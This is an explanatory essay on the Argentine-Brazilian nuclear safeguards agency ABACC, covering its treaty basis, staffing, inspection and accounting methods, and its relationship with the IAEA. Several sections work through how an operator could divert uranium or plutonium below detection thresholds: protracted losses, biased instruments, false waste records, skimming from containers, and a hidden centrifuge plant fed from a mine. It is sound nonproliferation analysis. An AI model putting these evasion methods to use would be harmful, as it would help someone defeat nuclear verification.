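In Article I, each state promises to use the nuclear material and facilities under its control only for peaceful purposes. It must not test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons, and must stop anyone else from doing so on its territory. It also must not receive, store or deploy them, so neither country can host an ally's nuclear weapons.

The same article bans every other nuclear explosive device, including devices for mining or digging canals, because nobody can yet distinguish them technically from weapons. The ban holds only "for as long as this technical limitation remains". This wording let both countries drop their old claim to peaceful explosions without admitting that they had been wrong. In practice the ban is permanent, because any device that could excavate a harbour could also be used as a weapon.

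Article II protects each country's right to research, produce and use nuclear energy, and to keep its industrial secrets. Article III protects nuclear propulsion, including for submarines, which mattered to Brazil's navy. The two governments set no ceiling on enrichment, not even the 20 per cent that Sábato had mentioned to Abdenur, and did not forbid reprocessing. Both states therefore kept their nuclear latency, and the treaty depends on inspectors noticing if either begins to exploit it.

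In Article IV, each state agreed to place all nuclear material in all its nuclear activities under the Common System, whether on its own soil or under its control elsewhere. This brought the home-built plants at Pilcaniyeu and Aramar under the system.

The Agreement provides only limited penalties, with no fines and no court. If one state commits "serious non-compliance", a term the text does not define, the other may suspend the Agreement in whole or in part, or terminate it. If it does, it must notify the heads of the United Nations and the Organization of American States. Diplomats handle disagreements about what the Agreement means.

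If one state caught the other diverting plutonium, suspending the agreement would be an odd remedy, because its inspectors could lose access to the plants that worried it. It would gain release from its own promises. The deterrent is therefore mostly the prospect that cheating would free the other state to arm and give it a reason to tell the world why.

Either state can also leave without alleging a breach or giving any other reason. It sends the other a diplomatic note, and the Agreement ends for both six months after the note arrives. The NPT requires only three months' notice, but a state leaving it must explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Argentina and Brazil must keep admitting inspectors until the Agreement ends, which gives the government that received the note half a year to ask questions and prepare.

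### Four commissioners and a dozen officials

ABACC has two bodies, a Commission that makes policy and a Secretariat that carries it out. Each state appoints two of the four commissioners. In 2022, according to Dunlap, each had one diplomat and one official from its nuclear bureaucracy. Brazil's nuclear official came from the National Nuclear Energy Commission, which operated research reactors, so one of the commissioners supervising the inspectors worked for an organisation they inspected.

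The commissioners approve the budget and appoint the professional staff. They also approve the General Procedures, the detailed rulebook of the Common System, and can update it as techniques change. Changing the basic guidelines in the Agreement's annex, such as the point at which uranium comes under control, requires an amendment to the treaty. *30 years of ABACC*, by Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues, likens the annex to a "stone clause". The paper is the fullest account of the agency's procedures by people who work there.

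The Secretariat sits in Rio de Janeiro. One Argentine and one Brazilian lead it and take turns, a year at a time, as secretary. Article XII gave the first turn to the country that did not host the headquarters, which meant Argentina. Ten more officials, five from each country, work under them. Pairs of officials, one of each nationality, run the main technical areas:

- planning each year's inspections and designing the procedures for each plant;
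- organising the missions;
- keeping the accounts of nuclear material;
- maintaining the equipment.

A Brazilian who wanted to suppress an unfavourable report about a Brazilian plant would have to get it past an Argentine with the same job, which is a reason to duplicate posts even in so small an office.

Argentina and Brazil each pay half of ABACC's budget, which Dunlap put at about $5 million a year in 2022. ABACC counted 75 facilities under safeguards in 2025, so it costs roughly $67,000 a year per facility. The agency saves money by using the two countries' existing laboratories instead of running its own. An Argentine laboratory may analyse a sample from a Brazilian plant, or the reverse.

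According to Marzo and colleagues, the amount of uranium ABACC monitors tripled over its first thirty years and the amount of plutonium grew fivefold, while the number of officials stayed the same. They present this as an incentive to work more efficiently. It could equally mean that each official has less time per kilogram, though more automated equipment may have made up some of the difference.

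### Engineers on loan

Article XIII requires the Secretariat to send Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. ABACC had 98 inspectors in 2025, none of them permanent staff. They are engineers, chemists and safeguards specialists who work in their own country's nuclear sector. Their governments propose them, the Commission lists those it considers qualified, and the Secretariat calls on them as needed. They answer only to the Secretariat during a mission and return to their jobs afterwards.

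Inspectors spend little of their year on missions. The 2020 inspections took 889 inspector-days, including preparation in Rio and writing up afterwards, or about nine days each for a pool of today's size. An agency that employed these inspectors full time would have to spend far more or inspect far less.

The arrangement also brings expertise. In 2014 Dunlap interviewed the two officials who ran ABACC's planning, Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina and Orpet Peixoto of Brazil. Fernández contrasted ABACC's inspectors with the IAEA's, who may have to examine technology they do not know in detail. Someone who makes reactor fuel knows where scrap collects and how long a shutdown normally lasts, and is harder to fool with a technical excuse. Each country also has a group of working engineers who have been inside the other's plants and can judge rumours about them. The Argentine ambassador who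 went to Setúbal in 1985 about talk of a Brazilian bomb had no such engineers to consult.

But Argentina's old fear that inspection would expose industrial secrets applies more strongly to expert inspectors, because an engineer from a rival industry is better placed than most people to steal them. Article XIV forbids everyone involved in the Common System to reveal confidential information, even after they have left it. Each state punishes its own nationals for breaches, wherever they commit them. If an Argentine inspector leaked details of a Brazilian centrifuge, Brazil would have to rely on Argentina to prosecute.

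The more serious worry is that ABACC depends on the two governments, which choose its commissioners, nominate its inspectors, fund it and lend it laboratories. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* nonetheless credits the agency's reputation partly to its independence in carrying out inspections. Peixoto and Fernández were more guarded, telling Dunlap that ABACC was not a nuclear police force and that it differed from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, which does not answer to national nuclear authorities.

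Both descriptions fit, because they concern different stages of the work. Governments decide before a mission who can be on the list of inspectors, which procedures apply and how much money is available, but they may not tell an inspector what to write during it.

How much this matters depends on who is cheating. If Brazil alone diverted material, the inspectors looking for it would be Argentines nominated by their own government, which would badly want to know, so their dependence on it would make the inspection stricter. The danger is that both governments might want to overlook the same thing, either because they have a joint weapons project or because they have quietly agreed not to press each other about small irregularities. Inspectors who share a profession and expect their own plants to be inspected in return might drift towards that kind of leniency without anyone ordering it. ABACC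 has no internal defence against this sort of collusion, so the IAEA's separate inspections matter a good deal. The IAEA carries them out under the Quadripartite Agreement, which it signed with the two countries and ABACC in December 1991.

### What happens when the figures disagree

Suppose an Argentine inspector at a Brazilian fuel plant finds less uranium than the plant's records show. Before the trip, staff in Rio briefed her on the plant and on any discrepancies left over from earlier visits, and gave her the accounts to check. She makes the first judgement on the shortfall herself. Her report must state what she checked, whether the checks were adequate, which discrepancies she resolved and what ABACC should do about the rest. Marzo and colleagues explain that these reports must be detailed and conclusive because inspectors then return to other jobs and are not available for the follow-up.

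The Secretariat evaluates the report a second time and tells Brazil's national safeguards authority what it concluded. Both countries kept such authorities when they created ABACC, and plant operators still answer to them. The Secretariat pursues every discrepancy at once, with an urgency that depends on the type and quantity of material and the plant's importance. Many discrepancies have innocent causes, such as a weighing error, a late entry in the books or material stuck in pipework.

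If nobody can explain the difference, it may become an anomaly, which the Secretariat reports to the Commission. The Commission then informs the state concerned, and the Agreement requires that state to correct the problem. If the Commission concludes that a state has broken its commitments, it informs both governments.

The treaty is stricter than the practice Marzo and colleagues describe. Article XIII requires the Secretariat to tell the Commission immediately about any discrepancy in a country's records that emerges when it evaluates an inspection. In their account, the Secretariat reports a discrepancy to the Commission only once it has become an anomaly. Filtering out weighing errors is sensible, since four part-time commissioners could not usefully deal with them all. But doing so gives the Secretariat's paired officials some discretion over when the other government's representatives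 hear of a problem.

The Commission can split evenly on a case. No third country has a seat, the Agreement contains no voting rule or tie-breaker, and Article XI leaves the Commission to write its own rules. Under either majority voting or unanimity, the two Brazilian commissioners could block a finding against Brazil by siding with their government. The Commission can ask the two states to form a group of experts to advise it, which might settle a dispute about measurements but would not settle one about intentions.

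Argentina would still have options if the Commission deadlocked. Its two commissioners would have seen the Secretariat's evidence, and one of them would probably be a diplomat who could take it directly to the foreign minister. Article XVIII sends disagreements to the two foreign ministries in any case. Article XIX does not require a finding by the Commission before a party suspends or terminates the Agreement, so Argentina could act on its own reading of the evidence.

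Other governments, such as those of Chile or the United States, would be worse off, because they would have only one neighbour's accusation against the other and no verdict from ABACC to rely on. This arrangement suits the agreement's first purpose, which was to let Argentina and Brazil reassure each other, but it is a weak basis for reassuring other countries.

### Presidents who were not on speaking terms

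Alfonsín and Sarney got on well, but their successors since 2019 mostly have not. Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, campaigned against the election of Alberto Fernández in Argentina and stayed away from his inauguration in December 2019. Fernández had visited Bolsonaro's rival, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, in prison that July. Lula was back in office when Argentina elected Javier Milei in 2023. Milei had called Lula corrupt and a communist, and Lula missed his inauguration.

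Inspections continued under both pairs of presidents. In 2020, with Bolsonaro and Fernández in office and much of the region closed by the pandemic, ABACC completed its verification plan and carried out 114 inspections. In 2025, under Lula and Milei, it carried out 119, compared with an average of about a hundred a year over three decades. The two countries, ABACC and the IAEA have also kept meeting in the committee that oversees their common work. Argentina's nuclear regulator coordinated the 23rd meeting in 2025, according to ENULA's *La ARN coordinó la 23 reunión del Comité de Enlace* (2025). ABACC hosted the 24th in Rio on 3 November 2026. A week earlier, ten new Argentine inspectors had taken ABACC's general safeguards course at the regulator's headquarters in Buenos Aires.

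The inspections have continued partly for institutional reasons. Stopping them would take a deliberate act, such as sending a diplomatic note or turning inspectors away, and a president would have to defend it abroad. Continuing them takes only a budget line, some borrowed engineers and officials who already know their counterparts, so even a president who dislikes his neighbour doesn't need to think about ABACC.

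These years were a fairly mild test, however, because the presidents quarrelled over ideology and each other's friends, not over nuclear weapons. Inspection counts also show only that the visits took place, not whether plant managers became slower to open doors or the Secretariat became more patient with unexplained differences. Argentina and Brazil have yet to face the harder case, in which one government publicly accuses the other of hiding nuclear material and the inspectors have to go in the following week.

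## How does an inspection show that no material is missing?

An inspector sent to a plant after such an accusation would do much the same work as on an ordinary visit. She would compare the uranium or plutonium she found with what the operator had declared, so her check would depend on documents the operator filled in long before she arrived.

### What the operator declares

For each plant under the Common System, ABACC relies on two documents. The operator describes the plant's design in the Technical Questionnaire, including its layout, the material it handles, the route that material takes and how staff measure it. The Application Manual lists the accounting and inspection measures for that plant.

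ABACC visits the building to check the questionnaire, because someone could remove material through a pipe or doorway missing from the drawings. It made 62 of these visits in 2021, in addition to 107 inspections, according to its *Annual Report 2021*.

The declared design is also used to divide the plant into material balance areas. In each area the operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves, and to measure the whole stock when necessary. A fuel plant might have one area for incoming uranium, another for the production line and another for finished fuel. Under the IAEA's rules a state can ask for a separate area around a process step that involves trade secrets, and inspectors then compare what goes into that step with what comes out. This partly answers the objection Saracho's directorate raised in 1985 that inspection would expose industrial secrets.

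The operator keeps a ledger for each area of receipts, shipments and losses to waste, backed by weight slips and laboratory results. The national authorities send these figures to ABACC, which processed 509 accounting reports in 2021. Usually once a year, the operator also measures all the material in the area and declares the result.

### Auditing the books

An imaginary fuel plant handles 100 tonnes of uranium a year, enriched to 4 per cent, which contains 4,000 kg of uranium-235. At the last inspection, the plant held 3,000 kg of uranium-235.

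At their briefing in Rio, the inspectors agree a sampling plan and collect seals, sample flasks, measuring instruments and audit working papers. *ABACC's Records Auditing Procedures*, by Nicolás, describes how the audit worked in the 1990s. ABACC and the IAEA have since moved the audit into shared software, but the arithmetic shows what an auditor looks for.

The inspector first checks that the operator's ledger still shows 3,000 kg on the date of the last inspection. If it doesn't, someone has changed an old entry. She then compares each change reported to ABACC with the ledger and its supporting papers, and adds any changes too recent to have been reported. Suppose the reported receipts exceed the reported shipments by 12 kg, and the recent changes add another 8 kg. The plant should then have 3,020 kg on its books today, and the operator's own total must match that exactly. Measurement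 error can't explain a difference, because both totals are sums of the same entries.

When something doesn't match, the inspector gives it a code that records whether the discrepancy changes the stock figure and which of five categories it falls into: a copying error by ABACC, rounding, a report not yet due, a late report or correction, or no explanation found. In the last case the operator or the national authority has to send an explanation. At the start of each month ABACC gave each national authority a list of its open discrepancies, and each one stayed on the list until someone resolved it.

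At the end of the audit, a representative of the operator or the national authority signs the form. The signature covers only the plant's book totals for the last inspection and for the day of the audit, not the inspector's findings. It prevents the operator from later giving a different total for that day. Nicolás explains that ABACC kept the forms simple because many of its borrowed inspectors knew reactors or measurement well but had little auditing experience.

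ABACC carried out 88 such audits in 2021. They show that the records agree with each other, but a careful cheat would also keep consistent records, so the inspectors have to look at the uranium.

### Fourteen missing kilograms

The basic check is a subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the stock that should be there according to the books, and the last is the stock the operator measured. Shipments here include anything that left as waste.

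The amount of material that can be unaccounted for without raising suspicion depends on the kind of plant. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), in Tennessee, teaches this with two simplified examples. A reactor core starts with 60 fuel assemblies, receives 20 fresh ones, sends out 20 used ones and ends with 60. The difference is zero, as it always should be, because assemblies are counted whole. A fuel plant starts with 203.5 kg of uranium, receives 600.1 kg of powder, ships 604.8 kg of pellets and ends with 195.6 kg, which leaves 3.2 kg unaccounted for. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone took it, because the instruments used to weigh and analyse loose material are slightly inaccurate, and some powder sticks to pipes and filters.

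The imaginary plant started the year with 3,000 kg of uranium-235. Another 4,000 kg came in and 3,980 kg went out, and at the end of the year the operator measured 3,006 kg. The material unaccounted for is 3,000 + 4,000 − 3,980 − 3,006 = 14 kg. Whether 14 kg is worrying depends on how large a gap measurement error alone would produce.

The IAEA expects a uranium fuel plant to close its material balance with a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, or 12 kg on 4,000 kg. That figure comes from operating experience in the 1970s. The accuracy targets for individual measurements are newer. ESARDA's *International Target Values* (2022) explains that they start from a database of more than thirty years of inspectors' measurements, each paired with the value the state had declared.

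The inspectors must now decide how big a gap should raise an alarm. Suppose they accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing is missing. Measurement errors roughly follow a bell curve, and 5 per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The alarm level is therefore 1.645 × 12 kg, or about 20 kg. The plant's gap of 14 kg is below that level, and a plant of this size with nothing missing would show a gap at least that large about one year in eight.

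If the operator has taken material, measurement error will make the measured gap smaller than the true loss half the time. For a 95 per cent chance of an alarm, the true loss must be 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level. That is 3.29 × 12 kg, or about 40 kg, just over half the 75 kg significant quantity for low-enriched uranium. So at this plant the subtraction alone would very probably reveal the loss of enough uranium for one bomb.

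The IAEA now usually keeps the false-alarm rate at about 1 per cent, because each false alarm means an investigation, and counts a 90 per cent chance of detection as high. With those figures, the smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect rises to 43 kg, which is still well below 75 kg.

### Where accounting fails

The uncertainty grows with the amount of material a plant handles, but the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. The table uses the same 5 per cent and 95 per cent odds and the accuracy the IAEA expects of each type of plant, which is 0.3 per cent for uranium fuel and 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing.

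| Plant | Handled in a year | Standard deviation | Loss it would reliably detect | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel | 4,000 kg of uranium-235 | 12 kg | 40 kg | 75 kg |
| Uranium fuel, ten times larger | 40,000 kg of uranium-235 | 120 kg | 395 kg | 75 kg |
| Small reprocessing | 240 kg of plutonium | 2.4 kg | 8 kg | 8 kg |
| Large reprocessing | 8,000 kg of plutonium | 80 kg | 263 kg | 8 kg |

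At the larger fuel plant, accounting alone is not enough. An operator could take more than five significant quantities before inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing, and the theft of one would raise an alarm only about 15 per cent of the time. The smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect reaches one significant quantity, 75 kg of uranium-235, at a fuel plant that processes about 7,600 kg of uranium-235 a year.

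Argentina and Brazil are well within this limit. A plant handling 40,000 kg of uranium-235 a year would make about a thousand tonnes of fuel, enough for some fifty large reactors, and neither country needs nearly that much. Much of Argentina's fuel is natural uranium, for which the significant quantity is 10 tonnes. Inspectors could reliably detect the loss of about 2 tonnes from a plant making 200 tonnes of this fuel a year.

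Missing material would be harder to detect at a reprocessing plant. If a plant separated more than about 240 kg of plutonium a year, measurement error could hide the loss of a bomb's worth. Neither country has a working reprocessing plant, so ABACC has never had to solve this problem, the hardest in nuclear accounting. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, a critical study from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues that accounting discrepancies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe stayed unresolved for years or even decades because the IAEA was reluctant to treat them as violations. More accurate instruments would have reduced the number of discrepancies, but would not have settled what to do about the rest.

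A patient operator could also stay under the alarm level. Suppose the imaginary plant loses 15 kg every year for five years. In any one year the chance of an alarm is only about one in three. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that a loss shifts the average of a series of balances, and that a shift is hard to see when it is small compared with the standard deviation. Adding the years together helps, because random errors partly cancel while losses accumulate. After five years the loss is 75 kg but the uncertainty has grown only to about 27 kg, so the chance of an alarm is nearly nine in ten. By then, however, the operator already has the 75 kg. And if the error comes from a scale that always reads slightly high, it accumulates as fast as the losses do, and the chance of an alarm after five years is still only about one in three.

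For this reason inspectors test the operator's instruments as well as the uranium. They watch staff calibrate the equipment and give them reference materials of known content to measure. Poor measurements make a theft easier to hide, so a plant whose uncertainty is much worse than its competitors' deserves attention even when its balance looks fine. Waste is a particular weak point because the IAEA expects measurements of a separate waste store to have a standard deviation of 25 per cent, so an operator could take uranium and record it as an unusually rich batch of waste.

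### How many containers to open

The subtraction uses the operator's own figures. If the operator takes 75 kg from the store and still declares 3,006 kg, the gap remains 14 kg and there is no alarm. To detect the theft, inspectors have to measure containers themselves and compare the results with the operator's list.

They can't measure everything, so they choose at random. Suppose the plant's stock sits in 200 containers with about 15 kg of uranium-235 in each. An operator who wants 75 kg has to empty five of them. If the inspectors check a fraction f of the containers, each empty one escapes with a probability of about 1 − f, and all five escape with a probability of about (1 − f)^5. Setting that equal to the chance of failure the inspectors will accept, and solving for the number of checks, gives the IAEA's formula:

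n = N(1 − β^(1/d))

Here n is the number of containers to check, N is the total, d is the number the operator must tamper with to get one significant quantity, and β is the accepted chance of missing all of them. With N = 200, d = 5 and β = 0.05, the formula gives 90.1, which the IAEA rounds up to 91. The formula is a slight approximation, and an exact calculation gives 90.

Checking nearly half the store is a lot of work for one visit, so inspectors often check fewer containers. The IAEA usually aims for a 90, 50 or 20 per cent chance of choosing at least one tampered container, which for this store takes 74, 26 or 9 checks. At the lowest level, an operator who has emptied some containers has a four in five chance of escaping detection on that visit, but the empty containers will still be there at the next one unless he refills them.

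He could also take a little from many containers instead of emptying a few. This makes the theft easier to sample but harder to measure, as the formula shows for the same 75 kg and the same 5 per cent chance of a miss:

| How the operator takes 75 kg | Containers affected | Containers to check | What the measurement must detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empties five containers | 5 | 91 | Nearly everything missing |
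| Takes half from each of ten | 10 | 52 | Half missing |
| Takes 2.5 per cent from every one | 200 | 3 | 2.5 per cent missing |

Inspectors count the containers, check their identity numbers and hold a radiation detector against many of them. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, so a quick reading will expose a container full of sand and give an estimate of the enrichment. Inspectors weigh a smaller number of containers. For uranium, they can also use a counter that fires neutrons into the container and measures the neutrons that come back from fission, which gives a better estimate of how much uranium-235 is inside. They take small samples from a few containers and send them to a laboratory, where chemists dissolve the material and measure its uranium content and enrichment far more precisely than any portable instrument can.

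ABACC's figures show the mixture of methods. Marzo and colleagues give the figures for 2020, the annual report gives them for 2021, and *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) gives them for 2023.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation measurements | 650 | 1,545 | 741 |
| Weighings | 177 | 169 | 179 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 38 | 42 |
| Seals applied or replaced | 805 | 1,043 | 862 |
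| ABACC cameras in use | 34 | 44 | 39 |

ABACC took 45 samples in 2025. The two countries had about sixteen conversion, fuel and enrichment plants in 2021, so if most of the samples came from such plants, each provided roughly three. That is the number the formula gives for catching an operator who skims equally from every container in one store, but it leaves little margin for a sample that goes wrong or a plant with several stores.

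Once the laboratory results are in, ABACC can compare the operator's figures with the inspectors' container by container and extrapolate the average difference to the whole store. Safeguards analysts also recalculate the plant's balance using the inspectors' measurements instead of the operator's. This matters if the operator has hidden part of a theft in false figures and let the rest appear as an ordinary measurement gap, because each part might not raise suspicion by itself.

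### Seals and cameras

After measuring a container, an inspector fits a seal to avoid having to measure it again at the next visit. The seal shows whether anyone has opened the container, though it does not stop them from doing so. The simplest seals join the ends of a wire and carry a number and unique markings. Others run a loop of optical fibre through the lid to a battery-powered circuit that records each opening. At the next visit the inspector examines the seal, the loop and the container itself, since a thief might leave the seal alone and cut through the back.

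Cameras cover places where material moves or where seals would get in the way of work. ABACC and the IAEA share many of these cameras and install digital certificates on them so that each agency can check that images come from the camera they are supposed to come from. During the pandemic, when the two agencies could not meet to install the certificates, ABACC staff watched the procedure over a video link. At the Embalse and Atucha II nuclear power stations in Argentina and Angra 2 in Brazil, the monitoring equipment also reports remotely on whether it is working. If a camera fails, a report the same day lets someone repair it before months of images are lost.

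Seals and cameras matter most where measurement is difficult. In 2021 Brazil moved used fuel from the Angra 2 reactor into dry storage in two campaigns, and ABACC's inspectors spent 139 inspector-days at the site checking the transfers. Fuel is much harder to check in a closed storage cask than in a pool, so it is better to identify each assembly before it goes in and then seal the cask so that the identification stays valid.

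A seal can only preserve what inspectors knew about a container when they applied it. If the container was already short of uranium and nobody noticed, the shortage can go unnoticed for years while the seal stays intact. A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a forklift can break one. In either case, inspectors need to measure the contents again.

### How often to come back

The interval between visits depends on the material's conversion time, which is the IAEA's estimate of how long a state would need to turn it into metal parts for a weapon. The IAEA published its standard goals in 2001.

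| Material | Conversion time | Longest time before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or high-enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Its rule is that the inspectors' limit should correspond approximately to the conversion time, but in every row the limit equals or exceeds the longest conversion time, which favours a state that cheats. A state that stole plutonium metal the day after a monthly visit could have finished weapon parts nearly three weeks before the next one. If the state were as well prepared as the conversion times assume, a monthly visit would prove the theft but give little warning.

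ABACC adjusts the interval between visits to each plant. Marzo and colleagues list factors including the size of the stock, the quality of the operator's measurements, how easily someone could reach the material, and how long the plant takes to produce a significant amount. The imaginary fuel plant handles 75 kg of uranium-235 every week, but annual visits are still acceptable there because a thief would need a second plant to enrich the uranium further.

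If inspectors visit on a regular schedule, the operator can prepare for them. He could borrow containers from another plant to fill the gaps in his store and return them after the inspectors leave. Inspectors can counter this by visiting both plants at once. They can also arrive at random and at short notice, as ABACC does at conversion and fuel plants in both countries. The operator then has to report production figures regularly, before he knows whether anyone will check them. If inspectors come on a few random days and the figures are right each time, he has probably told the truth on the other days too. ABACC and the IAEA also make unannounced visits to enrichment plants, where the concern is partly what the machines are producing.

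### The stock keeps growing

In 2025 ABACC had 45 cameras in place, and the material in its 75 facilities came to 4,780 significant quantities, up 13 per cent from 4,226 at the end of 2021. This total is the sum of the natural uranium, reactor fuel and plutonium, each divided by its own significant quantity. It is not a count of possible bombs, because most of the material would need enrichment or reprocessing before anyone could use it in a weapon.

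The plutonium stock grew fivefold over ABACC's first thirty years, and it will keep growing for as long as the reactors run. Since neither country reprocesses, nearly all of it is in used fuel from power reactors, which is much easier to account for than powder. Inspectors can count the assemblies and bundles, so the subtraction should give zero, and fuel in sealed storage needs little more than a check of its seals. The extra work falls mainly on the days when fuel moves. The growth therefore adds less to the workload of ABACC's small staff than it sounds, as long as the plutonium stays in the fuel. If either country began to separate it, inspectors would have to account for it as loose material, with a significant quantity of 8 kg and an expected error of 1 per cent.

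## What does the IAEA add, and what could both agencies miss?

ABACC cannot rule out collusion between its two members, so its findings do little to reassure Chile or a government deciding whether to sell nuclear equipment to either country.

Argentina and Brazil signed the Quadripartite Agreement with ABACC and the IAEA in Vienna on 13 December 1991, the day after the Bilateral Agreement came into force. Marzo and colleagues explain that the two governments wanted to show the rest of the world that their programmes were peaceful, but don't mention collusion.

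Suppliers also wanted more than mutual inspections. The US export law of 1978 already required comprehensive IAEA safeguards, and in 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), in which exporting countries agree common rules, adopted a similar condition. ABACC's inspections alone, however thorough, would not have met this requirement.

### Two agencies, two conclusions

The Quadripartite Agreement, whose text is in the Centre for International Law's *Agreement between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991), requires both countries to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all their nuclear activities. The IAEA must verify the findings of the Common System, partly through its own measurements. The agreement came into force on 4 March 1994, after Brazil's Congress approved it.

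ABACC collects the two countries' accounts of their nuclear material, sends the IAEA changes in stock every month, and passes on the report of every inspection it makes under the agreement. The two agencies plan their visits together and have about forty sets of common procedures for sharing equipment. ABACC (2025) reported that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA trained together in December 2025 on the procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants.

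The agreement also requires each agency to reach its own conclusion, which is harder when they share so much. For instance, when both want uranium samples, they take them together from the same randomly chosen containers. Suppose an operator has emptied five of the 200 containers in a store. If each agency chose nine containers separately, they would have about a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one empty. If they open the same nine, the chance is about 21 per cent. Sampling together disrupts the operator less and saves the agencies money, but it loses some of the benefit of having two inspectorates.

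Shared samples do protect against a dishonest or careless laboratory. ABACC relies on Argentine and Brazilian laboratories, while the IAEA has its own outside Vienna, so comparing their results should reveal a false one.

The IAEA also offers a way round a deadlock in ABACC's Commission. If the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nobody has diverted material, it can report the matter to the UN Security Council. Other disputes about the agreement can go to arbitration, but such a finding cannot, so the accused state can't use arbitration to delay it.

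Other governments still see very little of the evidence. The IAEA is not allowed to publish what it learns from inspections, except in summaries that the Board and the countries concerned have approved. Either country can also insist that inspectors read its most sensitive designs on its own premises or ABACC's, without taking copies to Vienna. Chile, for example, therefore has to trust the IAEA's conclusion, though it no longer has to rely only on the word of Argentina and Brazil.

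The precedent was a 1973 agreement, signed by the Euratom members that had no nuclear weapons, under which the IAEA verifies the findings of Euratom's own inspectorate. Argentina and Brazil obtained a promise that the IAEA would treat them no less favourably than any comparable regional system, in practice mainly Euratom. Unlike ABACC, Euratom has full-time inspectors and can penalise companies directly. In Euratom's early years, IAEA inspectors worked partly by watching Euratom's inspectors, whereas the Quadripartite Agreement gave priority to independent conclusions from the outset.

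### Joining the treaties

Agreeing to IAEA inspections made it easier for both governments to join the treaties they had resisted. They still had one objection to the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which let a member that suspected another of cheating request a special inspection. Argentina and Brazil thought such requests could themselves cause conflict. In 1992 the treaty's members adopted amendments, proposed by Argentina, Brazil and Chile, that left special inspections to the IAEA alone. This allowed the treaty to take effect in both countries in 1994.

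Argentina joined the NPT on 10 February 1995. Its foreign ministry expected membership to win other countries' confidence and, with it, access to their technology. Brazil had already accepted the same safeguards by another route, so it thought it had less to gain and waited three more years.

Sources disagree about when Brazil joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Marzo and colleagues give July 1998, when Brazil's Congress approved the treaty, but it became binding on 18 September 1998, when Brazil deposited its formal accession. Congress attached an understanding that the nuclear powers would take effective steps to end the arms race and eliminate their weapons. Some Brazilian officials still regret joining, pointing out that India stayed outside the treaty, tested weapons and later obtained nuclear cooperation from the United States anyway.

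The NPT made leaving ABACC less useful to a government that wanted a bomb. A country that ended the Bilateral Agreement would still have to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material as a member of the NPT. The inspections stayed the same, because the IAEA accepted the Quadripartite Agreement as meeting the treaty's requirements.

### The plant nobody declares

ABACC and the IAEA spend nearly all their effort on sites the two governments have declared. If ABACC had existed while Argentina was building Pilcaniyeu, its inspectors could have accounted for every gram of nuclear material at the country's declared plants and still not known about the secret one.

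Centrifuges would be easier to hide than a diffusion plant. The work of separating uranium isotopes is measured in separative work units. Producing weapon-grade uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 takes about 5,400 units and six tonnes of natural uranium, if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. A thousand centrifuges that each perform five units a year could do it in about thirteen months. At the efficiency of a modern commercial plant, about 50 kilowatt-hours per unit, they would draw roughly 30 kilowatts, no more than a small workshop. A diffusion plant would need about fifty times as much power for the same output in the same time. A clandestine centrifuge plant would probably be less efficient than a commercial one, but the Brazilian diplomat who studied Pilcaniyeu's electricity supply would still have learned little from the power lines of such a plant.

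The uranium could come straight from a mine instead of a declared store. Under the Quadripartite Agreement, full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that, the two countries need only tell the IAEA about certain imports and exports. Brazil's mine at Caetité, in Bahia state, was designed for about 400 tonnes of uranium concentrate a year, and six tonnes of uranium is less than 2 per cent of that. If someone took it from the mine to a secret purification plant, it would never enter the accounts that inspectors use to calculate what is missing.

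Both agencies could also miss material that predates their inspections. Inspectors checked the two countries' opening declarations in 1994, and every later balance starts from those figures. If a government had left out a few kilograms of uranium that it had enriched or bought in the 1980s, its books could have balanced ever since. Brazil's parallel programme had bought high-enriched uranium from China, so an omission was conceivable, although there is no evidence that either country hid any material. Inspectors can look for such omissions by comparing old operating records with the stock, as the IAEA did in North Korea in 1992, when it found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared.

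The agencies have some ways to find a hidden plant. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to laboratories that can identify single particles of uranium. ABACC took 38 swipe samples in 2020. A particle enriched beyond the declared level might come from secret work in the same building, or from the clothes of someone who also worked elsewhere. The IAEA also studies satellite images, trade records and information from other governments. Argentine and Brazilian engineers know one another, which makes it harder to move a large team to a secret project without a colleague noticing.

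But a clue does not guarantee inspectors access to a site. If the IAEA suspects that a state has an undeclared site, it can request a special inspection, and its Board can demand one if the state refuses. The IAEA has tried to force a special inspection only once, in North Korea in 1993, and North Korea refused.

### What the Additional Protocol would allow

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret enrichment programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared material. Some of the work took place at a site that inspectors were already visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement whose standard text its Board approved in 1997. It gives the IAEA more information and broader access so that it can look for undeclared activity.

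| Place | Under the Quadripartite Agreement | With an Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The state reports certain imports and exports of concentrate | The state also declares each mine's location and capacity, and the IAEA may visit |
| Workshops making centrifuge parts | No routine declaration or access | The state declares the workshops, and the IAEA may ask to visit |
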